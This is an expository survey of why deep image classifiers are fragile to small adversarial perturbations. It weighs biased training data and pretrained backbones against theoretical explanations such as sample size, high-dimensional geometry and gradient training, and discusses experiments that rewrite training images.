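# Whether Biased Training Data or Weak Pretrained Backbones Make Deep Learning Models Fragile to Small Input Changes

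## What adversarial fragility is and how data or a backbone could cause it

Adversarial fragility is the tendency of a machine learning model to give wrong outputs after small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, but after pixel changes too small for a person to notice, it puts the photograph in a different class, often with high confidence. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing only on ordinary inputs.

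A model may be fragile because its training data misrepresent the task, so that the network learns the wrong patterns. The cause may also be the backbone, the pretrained network on which most current models are built. An engineer could in principle replace the data or the backbone. But fragility may instead come from high-dimensional inputs or the usual way of training.

### Defining and measuring fragility

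Write f for the classifier and x for an input, here the list of pixel values in an image. Suppose the classifier gives x its correct label y. An adversarial example is then an input x + δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, and the norm ‖·‖ fixes how to measure the change. Work on images mostly uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which allows a few larger changes if the rest stay small.

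Some researchers compare the new prediction with the old prediction, or with the true label of the altered image, rather than with the true label of the original. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, point out that the three comparisons give nearly the same result when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. When large changes are allowed, the results differ. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could be expected to recover the original label from that.

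Adversarial changes also differ from what *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calls common perturbations, such as sensor noise, blur and JPEG compression, which occur regardless of the model. An attacker chooses δ to cause errors in a particular network.

The standard way to pick it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. PGD repeats the step

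xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value a small distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the result back within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes only one such step.

PGD sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Its step size is fixed, and on a very confident network the gradient can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combined four attacks that need no hand-tuning into AutoAttack. Two are improved forms of PGD, and one, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The paper tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models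 that were supposed to be robust. For 13 of them, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 10%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images while the model learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

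min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for weights θ that keep the loss low under that attack. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack with ε = 0.3. After adversarial training, a network of the same design scored 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

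Robustness is harder to achieve on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the 2017 method reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack with the same budget, so even that model fails on about a quarter of the images when attacked.

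### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with something much simpler than a deep network. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, which gives the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every product then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

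ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m,

where m is the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the product ε · n is 96.4. The score can move by 96.4m even though no single value moves by more than about 3% of its range. If the average weight m is 0.01, the shift is 0.96.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much scores vary between images. Suppose, for illustration, that all weights have size m and that pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Scores would then have a standard deviation of 0.25 · m · √3,072, or about 13.9m, and the attack would move a score by seven times that amount. The real ratio may be much smaller, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and trained weights line up with whatever separates the classes.

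Random noise does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift under the same assumptions is ε · m · √n, or 1.7m, about 1/55 of the shift an attacker can cause. Training on noise is a correspondingly poor defence. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε and 17.9% after adversarial training.

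By this arithmetic, larger inputs should be easier to attack, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on the same pictures at four resolutions. One of their models was an EfficientNet, a common image network, trained adversarially on photographs of vegetable seeds. Attacking 90% of images successfully required a root-mean-square change of about 6.6 out of 255 at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 1.2 at 400 × 400. They leave open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

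This argument is less secure for deep networks than for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a deep network behaves almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above shows that many invisible changes can add up to one large change, even without bad data or a pretrained network, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

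### Backbones and heads

Most image models consist of two parts. The backbone g turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and a small head h turns the features into an answer, so the prediction is h(g(x)). *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the dominant design in computer vision. It is appealing because backbones can be reused. For example, a hospital with a few thousand labelled scans can take a backbone that someone else trained on millions of images and add only the head.

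There are two usual ways to adapt such a model. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains a single linear layer, so the score is v·g(x) and only the weights v change. Fine-tuning updates the backbone as well. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in whether the weights start at pretrained or random values. The starting values can affect ordinary accuracy substantially. Pretraining a ResNet-50, a widely used network, on unlabelled images from the large ImageNet collection raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94% to 98%. A robust backbone is one that was pretrained adversarially.

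### What "biased data" can mean

The phrase covers several defects. The most familiar is the spurious feature, a pattern that correlates with a label in the data but does not define it. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. It works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used that to estimate the odds of disease. Spurious correlations also mislead newer models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 that affect large vision-language models, including one that makes them tend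 to report that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

*UNMASK* (2026) formally defines an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. The inequality can hold for a cow's horns as well as for the grass around it, so someone has to judge that horns help define a cow and grass does not. We also can't conclude much about a given model from the presence of a spurious correlation, because the model may rely on only some of those in the data.

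Skewed sampling is a different defect, in which the data show some cases too often or in unrepresentative circumstances. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of clinics that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. They define dataset bias as whatever a model would reproduce even if it made no errors on its training distribution. This bias is hard to measure. One popular test trains a network to identify which collection an image came from. On three large web collections, a network reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for human experts. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the network's accuracy to faint marks left by resizing images of different original resolutions. When they grouped the images by content, accuracy dropped to near chance.

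The remaining defect is mislabelling. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and retrained their classifiers. When the images revealed little about which group a patient belonged to, accuracy did not fall significantly, apparently because the model learned the right rule from the correctly labelled group.

This alone does not amount to adversarial fragility. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is too small to remove a meadow from a photograph, so a spurious feature contributes to fragility only if a small change can trigger or suppress the network's response to it. Wrong labels can cause fragility more directly. A network that fits a mislabelled image exactly has to assign the wrong class to a region around it, and an attacker may then be able to move correctly labelled neighbours into that region with a small change.

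### Signal that is real but fragile

A dataset with none of these defects can still teach fragile patterns. Suppose a faint texture raises certain pixel values by 0.02 on average in pictures of cats and lowers them by 0.02 in pictures of dogs. Over many pixels, this texture reliably distinguishes the two animals, both in the training set and in new photographs. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 can shift the average in a cat picture from +0.02 to −0.011, so that the texture indicates a dog.

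*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this idea precisely. A feature φ assigns a number to each input x, and each label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is clearly positive, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst δ for each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage models from using non-robust features. The paper supports this account with experiments that altered training images to contain either mainly robust features or only non-robust ones.

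These patterns are not bias in the ordinary sense, because the labels are right, the sample may be fair, and more data of the same kind would only confirm them. Geirhos and colleagues still count reliance on them as a kind of shortcut, since an attack in effect tests the model on systematically different data. But their remedy for a biased sample, adding data that break the correlation, has no obvious counterpart when the correlation holds for cats in general and not just in the sample.

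Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples are adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained network rather than a predictive pattern in the data. Testing for attack transfer, where an example made on one model also succeeds against another, seems to distinguish the two kinds, since independently trained models would share the data's patterns but not each other's quirks. The test is weaker for pretrained models, because two models built on the same backbone also share its quirks.

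### What "weak backbone" can mean

A backbone may have fragile features, meaning that g(x + δ) is far from g(x) even when δ is small. Under linear probing, the score then changes by v·(g(x + δ) − g(x)), and the head can limit this change only by giving little weight to the features that move, even if they are useful. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found strong correlations between how vulnerable backbones were on ImageNet and how vulnerable they were after linear probing on other tasks, as one would expect if the head inherits the backbone's fragility.

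A network can also be fragile because it has too little capacity. A boundary that keeps every image and its surrounding ε-ball on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, though they could learn the task with ordinary training. Better data would not fix such a network, because it is too small for the robust version of the task.

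A backbone may also be a poor match for the task. One trained on everyday photographs may barely separate two kinds of tissue in a scan, though it could be adequate for telling cats from dogs. To classify the tissue, a linear head must put large weights on small feature differences, and those weights also magnify any changes an attacker causes in the features.

### Why the two causes overlap

The two possible causes overlap, since a backbone is itself a product of data. Goldblum and colleagues name architecture, pretraining algorithm and pretraining dataset as the main influences on a backbone's performance, and Geirhos and colleagues add the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. These factors interact, so a flaw in the data can harm one architecture and not another. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training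 images and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned to classify the shapes by position. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

Published rankings of backbones seldom separate the effects of architecture, size, training data and training method. In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, backbones pretrained on labelled images ranked higher, but often because they were trained on more images. At equal dataset size, self-supervised backbones, which learn without human labels, did better. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared two popular backbones, CLIP and DINOv2, with the same architecture and size and found that neither was consistently better. Even a consistent difference would have been hard to explain, because CLIP learns from images with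 captions and DINOv2 from images alone, and their training datasets also differ.

Assigning cause takes comparisons that change one ingredient at a time, under the same attack and the same budget.

| What stays the same | What changes | What a difference in robust accuracy would show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone (frozen) and type of head | Task data | The task data affect fragility | The part played by the pretraining data |
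| Task data and type of head | Backbone | The choice of backbone affects fragility | Whether its data, architecture, objective or optimiser is responsible |
| Architecture and task data | Pretrained start or random start (no backbone) | Pretraining adds or removes fragility | Which property of the pretraining does so |
| Architecture, objective and optimiser | Pretraining data | Data act through the backbone | Whether other architectures would react alike |
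| All data and architecture | Training objective | Neither data nor architecture fixes the outcome alone | Why the ordinary objective leads to fragile solutions |

If the comparison with no backbone shows that a network trained from random weights is just as fragile as a pretrained one, a weak backbone cannot be a necessary cause. The MNIST result above belongs in the last row because the same design and dataset gave 6.4% or 95.6% under the one-step attack, depending on the training objective.

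Changing only the pretraining data is the most direct test of how data act through a backbone, but repeating the pretraining takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning makes backbones harder to compare because training on the task data changes them. Linear probing avoids this, but the model it tests cannot adapt its features to the task. Careless matching of models can also change the size of an effect considerably. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget lost an average of 12.0 percentage points of ordinary accuracy compared with the best ordinary model of any design, but 7.6 points compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture.

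## Mathematical results on where fragility comes from

Several theorems show that a model can be fragile even under idealized conditions in which every label is correct, the training examples are a fair sample, and the network has no pretrained part. Neither biased data nor a weak backbone can explain fragility under those conditions. Depending on the theorem, the cause is a shortage of examples, the way the data fill the input space, or gradient-based training.

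### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a learner needs for ordinary accuracy and how many for robust accuracy. Their main model is very simple. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + σg.

Here μ is a fixed vector unknown to the learner, g is independent standard normal noise in each of d coordinates, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The vector μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate is about 1, while σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large and σ is near that limit, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

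One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = y₁x₁ and classifies each new input by the sign of w·x. With high probability, this rule errs on at most 1% of new inputs. It works because w is μ plus noise, so the score w·x for a new positive input contains the term μ·μ = d, while the noise terms mostly cancel, leaving only about σ²√d.

However, as with any linear classifier, an attacker can lower the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The terms in this sum cannot cancel, and most of each |wᵢ| is noise that the learner copied from its single example.

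With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, scores for positive inputs average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. An attack with ε = 0.25, a twentieth of σ, lowers the score by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong about half the time. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise in w shrinks and the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800.

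Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the attack becomes harmless once n is large compared with (εσ)². At the maximum permitted noise, (εσ)² is a constant times ε²√d. For the same ε, robustness in a hundred times as many dimensions therefore requires ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

A cleverer learning method would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when the coordinates of μ are themselves random, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half if

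n ≤ constant · ε²√d / log d.

Let z be the best estimate of μ from n training examples. Based on those examples alone, new positive inputs are expected to scatter around z and new negative inputs around −z. If every coordinate of z is within the attacker's limit ε, the attacker can subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. With few examples, every coordinate of z stays close to zero, so the attack stays within the limit. It works on every model trained on those examples, whatever its architecture, because z depends only on the examples.

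The remedy is more data of the same kind, which others later supplied as large synthetic datasets, so this fragility does not come from dataset bias. The amount of data needed depends on the distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding layer reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

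Results on CIFAR-10 also show some sign of a data shortage. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified essentially all of its training images but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of test images correctly when there was no attack. We would expect this pattern if the dataset were large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robust accuracy, though it does not show that the √d law holds for photographs.

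### The shape of the data

More examples cannot help if no robust classifier exists for the task. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for conditions under which that is so. They treat an image with n values as a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ and a classifier as a division of the cube into regions, one per class. Take a class c whose region fills at most half the cube, and let U_c be the highest value of the class's probability density, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. Then a random image from class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

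1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The argument starts with the set of points outside the region of class c, which fills at least half the cube. In high dimensions, extending such a large set by even a short distance ε in all directions makes it cover nearly the whole cube, whatever its shape. This is called concentration of measure. Only images outside the extended set are safe from attack. They occupy a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), so the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U_c times that volume.

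Suppose two classes are each spread evenly over their own half of the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 cube. Then U_c = 2, and for ε = 1 the formula gives at least 98.6%. This ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55.4, and it equals a root-mean-square change of 4.6 out of 255 per value.

This bound is less informative about real networks than it may seem. It holds even for a classifier that labels every point of the cube correctly, but then the attacked image really does belong to the other class. Schmidt and colleagues made a related objection to a similar theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, whose limits also apply to human vision. People usually recognise adversarial examples without trouble, so a limit that people and networks share cannot explain why the networks do worse. The bound also depends on the norm. For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that most benchmarks use, the subtracted term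 is about 5U_c, so the bound is negative and gives no information.

The weakest point is the assumption about U_c. An image drawn uniformly from the cube looks like television static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so each class may occupy a tiny part of the cube, where its density is very high. Shafahi and colleagues listed this as one way to avoid the fragility their theorems predict, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) built a theory on it.

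"Concentration" has two meanings in this research. Pal and colleagues call a class "concentrated" when nearly all its probability lies in a very small volume, and they prove that robustness requires this. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, reports that datasets with high concentration are inevitably non-robust. There, the term refers to concentration of measure, a different property, so the two statements do not conflict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a class that fits in a tiny volume "localized".

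In the theorem by Pal and colleagues, the data lie in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier makes at most a share δ of errors under attacks of Euclidean size ε, then for at least one class there is a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has

volume(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The reason is that a safe point must lie at least ε inside its region, and in high dimensions very little of a region is that far inside. If we peel a layer only 0.01 thick off a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, what remains is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the original volume. The safe points all have to fit in a remainder like that.

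Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness, since two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability on its own set, and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists whose robust error is at most δ + γ. Roughly, it predicts a class everywhere within ε of that class's set. They also give an example where one class sits in a small cap of a sphere, with a density that grows without limit towards the centre of the cap. The impossibility bound then gives no information, and a single flat cut through the sphere gives a robust classifier.

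It is hard to check directly whether photographs meet both conditions. Pal and colleagues cite human vision and networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness on standard datasets as evidence that robust classifiers exist for natural images. If they are right, the impossibility theorems do not explain the fragility of image models. But their proof gives no general way to find the robust classifier, and Bubeck and colleagues had already described settings in which training a robust classifier takes much more computation than training an ordinary one.

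### Why larger images are easier to attack

Networks for large images tend to be easier to fool than networks for small ones, but Shafahi and colleagues showed that this need not support the geometric account. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness does not change, apart from scale. Every classifier for the small digits is open to attacks of Euclidean size ε if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is open to attacks of size bε. Since the enlarged image has b² times as many pixels, the change per pixel is the same. Ordinarily trained networks were still far easier to attack on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to weak training, because adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

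The complexity of the images may matter more to a network's fragility than their size. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have nearly the same number of values, 3,072 and 3,136, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In the resolution experiment mentioned earlier, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large originals rather than enlarging small ones. They built three datasets: 4,500 pictures of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 pictures of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that a network had to trace to one of ten image generators. Before running any attacks, they checked whether the classes were localised. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box around its images, with sides aligned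 to the main directions of variation, and wrote that volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrank even faster than exponentially as n grew. At these values, the impossibility bound falls far below zero for any attack of realistic size.

The exact values of λ call for some caution because the box describes altered copies of the photographs as much as the photographs themselves. The calculation needs more images per class than there are values in an image, so the researchers had to create at least 30,000 per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

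They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and four kinds of protection (none, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training). For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per value needed to attack 90% of images successfully. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this measure fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the generator task. The trend appeared even though the theorems that predict it do not apply to such localised data.

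It probably does not reflect a limit on all classifiers. A classifier for 400 × 400 photographs could shrink them to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels, then pass them to a small-image classifier. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so by this measure the best classifier for large images is at least as robust as the best one for small images, though shrinking may reduce its ordinary accuracy. The networks in the study fell well short of that, which suggests that the networks or their training are responsible.

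Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues more cautiously leave the cause open. Their experiment cannot rule out the backbone either, because all four architectures had a pretrained backbone. Three started from ImageNet weights, and the fourth used a frozen CLIP image encoder.

The CLIP models resize every picture to 224 × 224 before the encoder processes it, so the encoder's input stayed the same size as the original pictures got larger. Yet on the food pictures, the mean squared change needed to attack an undefended CLIP model still fell by a factor of 6.5. One possible reason is that an attacker controls few values in a 64 × 64 picture, and enlarging the picture smooths the attacker's changes.

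### Gradient training

A network can be fragile even before training, when biased data cannot be the cause. Daniely and Shacham, Bubeck and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues proved that small input changes can flip the output of many kinds of network with random weights, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this work to convolutional networks. But training changes the weights, so these proofs do not establish what happens in a trained network.

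Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, took up the trained case. Many settings of the weights fit the same training examples, and gradient training favours some of them, a tendency known as implicit bias. For networks with two layers of weights and standard ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, earlier work had identified the favoured solutions. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training pushes the weights θ in a direction that meets the first-order conditions for this problem:

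minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where N(x) is the network's output. In other words, training leans towards the smallest weights that still separate the examples by a fixed margin. For a linear classifier, this also keeps the boundary as far as possible from the examples. Vardi and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network it can do the opposite.

They consider m training examples of length √d that are almost at right angles to one another, with both labels well represented. A sufficiently wide network can classify all of them so that flipping any answer takes a change of length proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If m is small enough compared with d, every network that meets the conditions above is much more fragile. One vector,

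z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m), with length at most a constant times √(d/m),

flips every training example when the attacker subtracts it from the positive ones and adds it to the negative ones.

One of their examples shows why small weights can be harmful. Let d = 10,000, and let each training example have the value 100 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Half the examples are positive and half negative. A robust network gives each example its own unit, which switches on only when the value in that coordinate exceeds 50. No change shorter than 50 can flip an answer, because it cannot switch on any other unit. A second network halves the weights and sets the thresholds to zero. It gives the same output on every training example, and its smaller weights make it better by the criterion that training favours. But any increase in a coordinate that was 0 now switches on its unit. An attacker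 can therefore flip a positive example with a change of length 2.83, by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each of those 5,000 units responds only a little, but their combined response exceeds that of the correct unit.

This theorem holds for arbitrary labels. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues used random inputs with random labels, so nothing the networks learned could generalize to new data, yet a single small vector z changed the predicted class of nearly all the training examples. Because z depends only on the training set, it works against every two-layer network that such training can produce. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks even when the data contain no predictive pattern, which makes transfer weaker evidence that a model relies on predictive but non-robust features. The theorem limits the number of examples, but in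 the experiments the effect persisted with many more examples than dimensions. Networks between 100 and 8,000 units wide were about equally fragile.

The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) moved the analysis to clustered data and found networks that classify new inputs almost perfectly but are still fragile. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, then showed what such a network learns. Their data form k clusters whose centres are orthogonal vectors of length √d. Some clusters are positive and the rest negative, and each input is labelled only with its class.

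A robust network would have a separate detector for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights instead makes every positive unit respond to the average of all the positive cluster centres, and every negative unit to the average of the negative ones. The trained network has nearly perfect ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero once an attacker can make changes of length proportional to √(d/k). A network with separate detectors would withstand changes proportional to √d.

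The averaging is harmful because one attack can use all the clusters at once. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them positive, and the input is the centre of a positive one. The attacker subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative centre. Because the centres are at right angles to each other, these 100 steps make a vector of length only 0.1√d, while the nearest other cluster centre is 1.41√d away. But the steps' effects on the averaged units add up in full and cancel the network's margin for the right class.

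Finer labels remove the fragility in this model. If each training example is labeled with its cluster and not just its class, gradient descent learns one cluster per unit, and the resulting classifier withstands changes proportional to √d. But the labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is as fragile as before. Gradient descent avoids that network when given cluster labels but learns a fragile one when given only class labels, so fragility here depends on both the data and the training method.

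On real images, finer labels reduced fragility but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, either with the usual ten labels or with the ten classes merged into two. When both were tested on the two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust, and the same happened on MNIST. However, networks trained with all ten labels, the standard setup for CIFAR-10, are still fragile.

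If the training method contributes to fragility, a different method might reduce it. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small networks one layer at a time and found them more robust than conventionally trained ones, but tested them only with one-step attacks and random noise.

### From the theorems to real models

Together, these proofs show that neither biased data nor a pretrained backbone is necessary for fragility. They don't establish how much each mechanism contributes to a real model's fragility. Xiong and colleagues found that most formal work on data and robustness relies on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The theorems on gradient training also simplify the network. Vardi's and Li's analyses cover two-layer networks, while a ResNet-50 has about 50 layers.

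Some of the conditions are also extreme. The feature-averaging theorem requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰. With ten clusters and a constant of 1, that is ten billion dimensions, whereas a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. The condition is probably stronger than necessary, since Li and colleagues observed the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The assumption of near-right angles is another idealisation, because pixel values are never negative and so two raw photographs usually point in broadly similar directions.

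Simplicity matters less for the sample-size result because, as Schmidt and colleagues argue, a lower bound for an easy problem also holds for any harder problem that contains it. But their bound assumes the learner has no information about μ beyond its n examples. A backbone pretrained on related data could supply such information, and the bound would then no longer give the number of task examples the learner needs. A good backbone might therefore make up for a small dataset.

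The result from Vardi and colleagues is less encouraging about the benefits of a better backbone, because it holds for any starting weights, including pretrained ones, as long as training continues until the loss approaches zero. In their experiments, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Fine-tuning normally stops long before that, so a real model may keep more of its backbone's robustness or fragility than the theorem suggests.

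## Experiments that rewrite the training images

The theorems don't establish what makes networks fragile on real photographs. One way to investigate is to rewrite the training images, keep the network and training method the same, and measure how accuracy and robustness change. Most such work goes back to two kinds of dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 in 2019. In one, the images appear to be mislabeled, and the other was designed to contain only features that still predict the label under attack.

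### Images that look mislabelled

The apparently mislabelled images come from an ordinary attack:

1. Train a network A on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training image x, pick a target class t.
3. Run PGD against A to find an image x′ within the budget of x that A assigns to class t.
4. Store x′ with the label t and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network B on the stored pairs, then test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

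The change to each image was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, which is a root-mean-square change of 2.3 out of 255 per value. This is small enough that x′ still looks like x to a person, so the label t looks wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, what the picture shows has no connection to its label. With fixed targets, t is always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so pictures of birds have the label "cat" and pictures of cats have the label "deer". What the picture shows then predicts the training label, but by a rule that fails on the test images. A network that learned this rule perfectly would label every test bird a cat and score 0%.

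Network B scored 63.3% after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on fixed ones. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images scored 95.3%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Ilyas and colleagues also found the effect on larger photographs, reaching 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

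Network B is trained only on the stored images and labels. The true content of those images is useless or misleading, so anything B learns that helps on the test set must come from the small changes that the attack made. In the cat texture example, the attack adds the faint texture to a picture of a bird, and B learns to associate the texture with the label "cat". Real cats in the test set also have this texture, so B classifies them correctly.

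Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* why this points to the data. If A were instead fragile because it put a large weight on a pattern that doesn't help predict the class of natural images, the attack would add that pattern, and B would learn to rely on it. B would then do no better than guessing on the test images, where the pattern is unrelated to class t.

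This makes the experiment more informative than attack transfer, which Vardi and colleagues showed can occur even with random labels. B can classify new inputs, which no network could learn to do from random labels.

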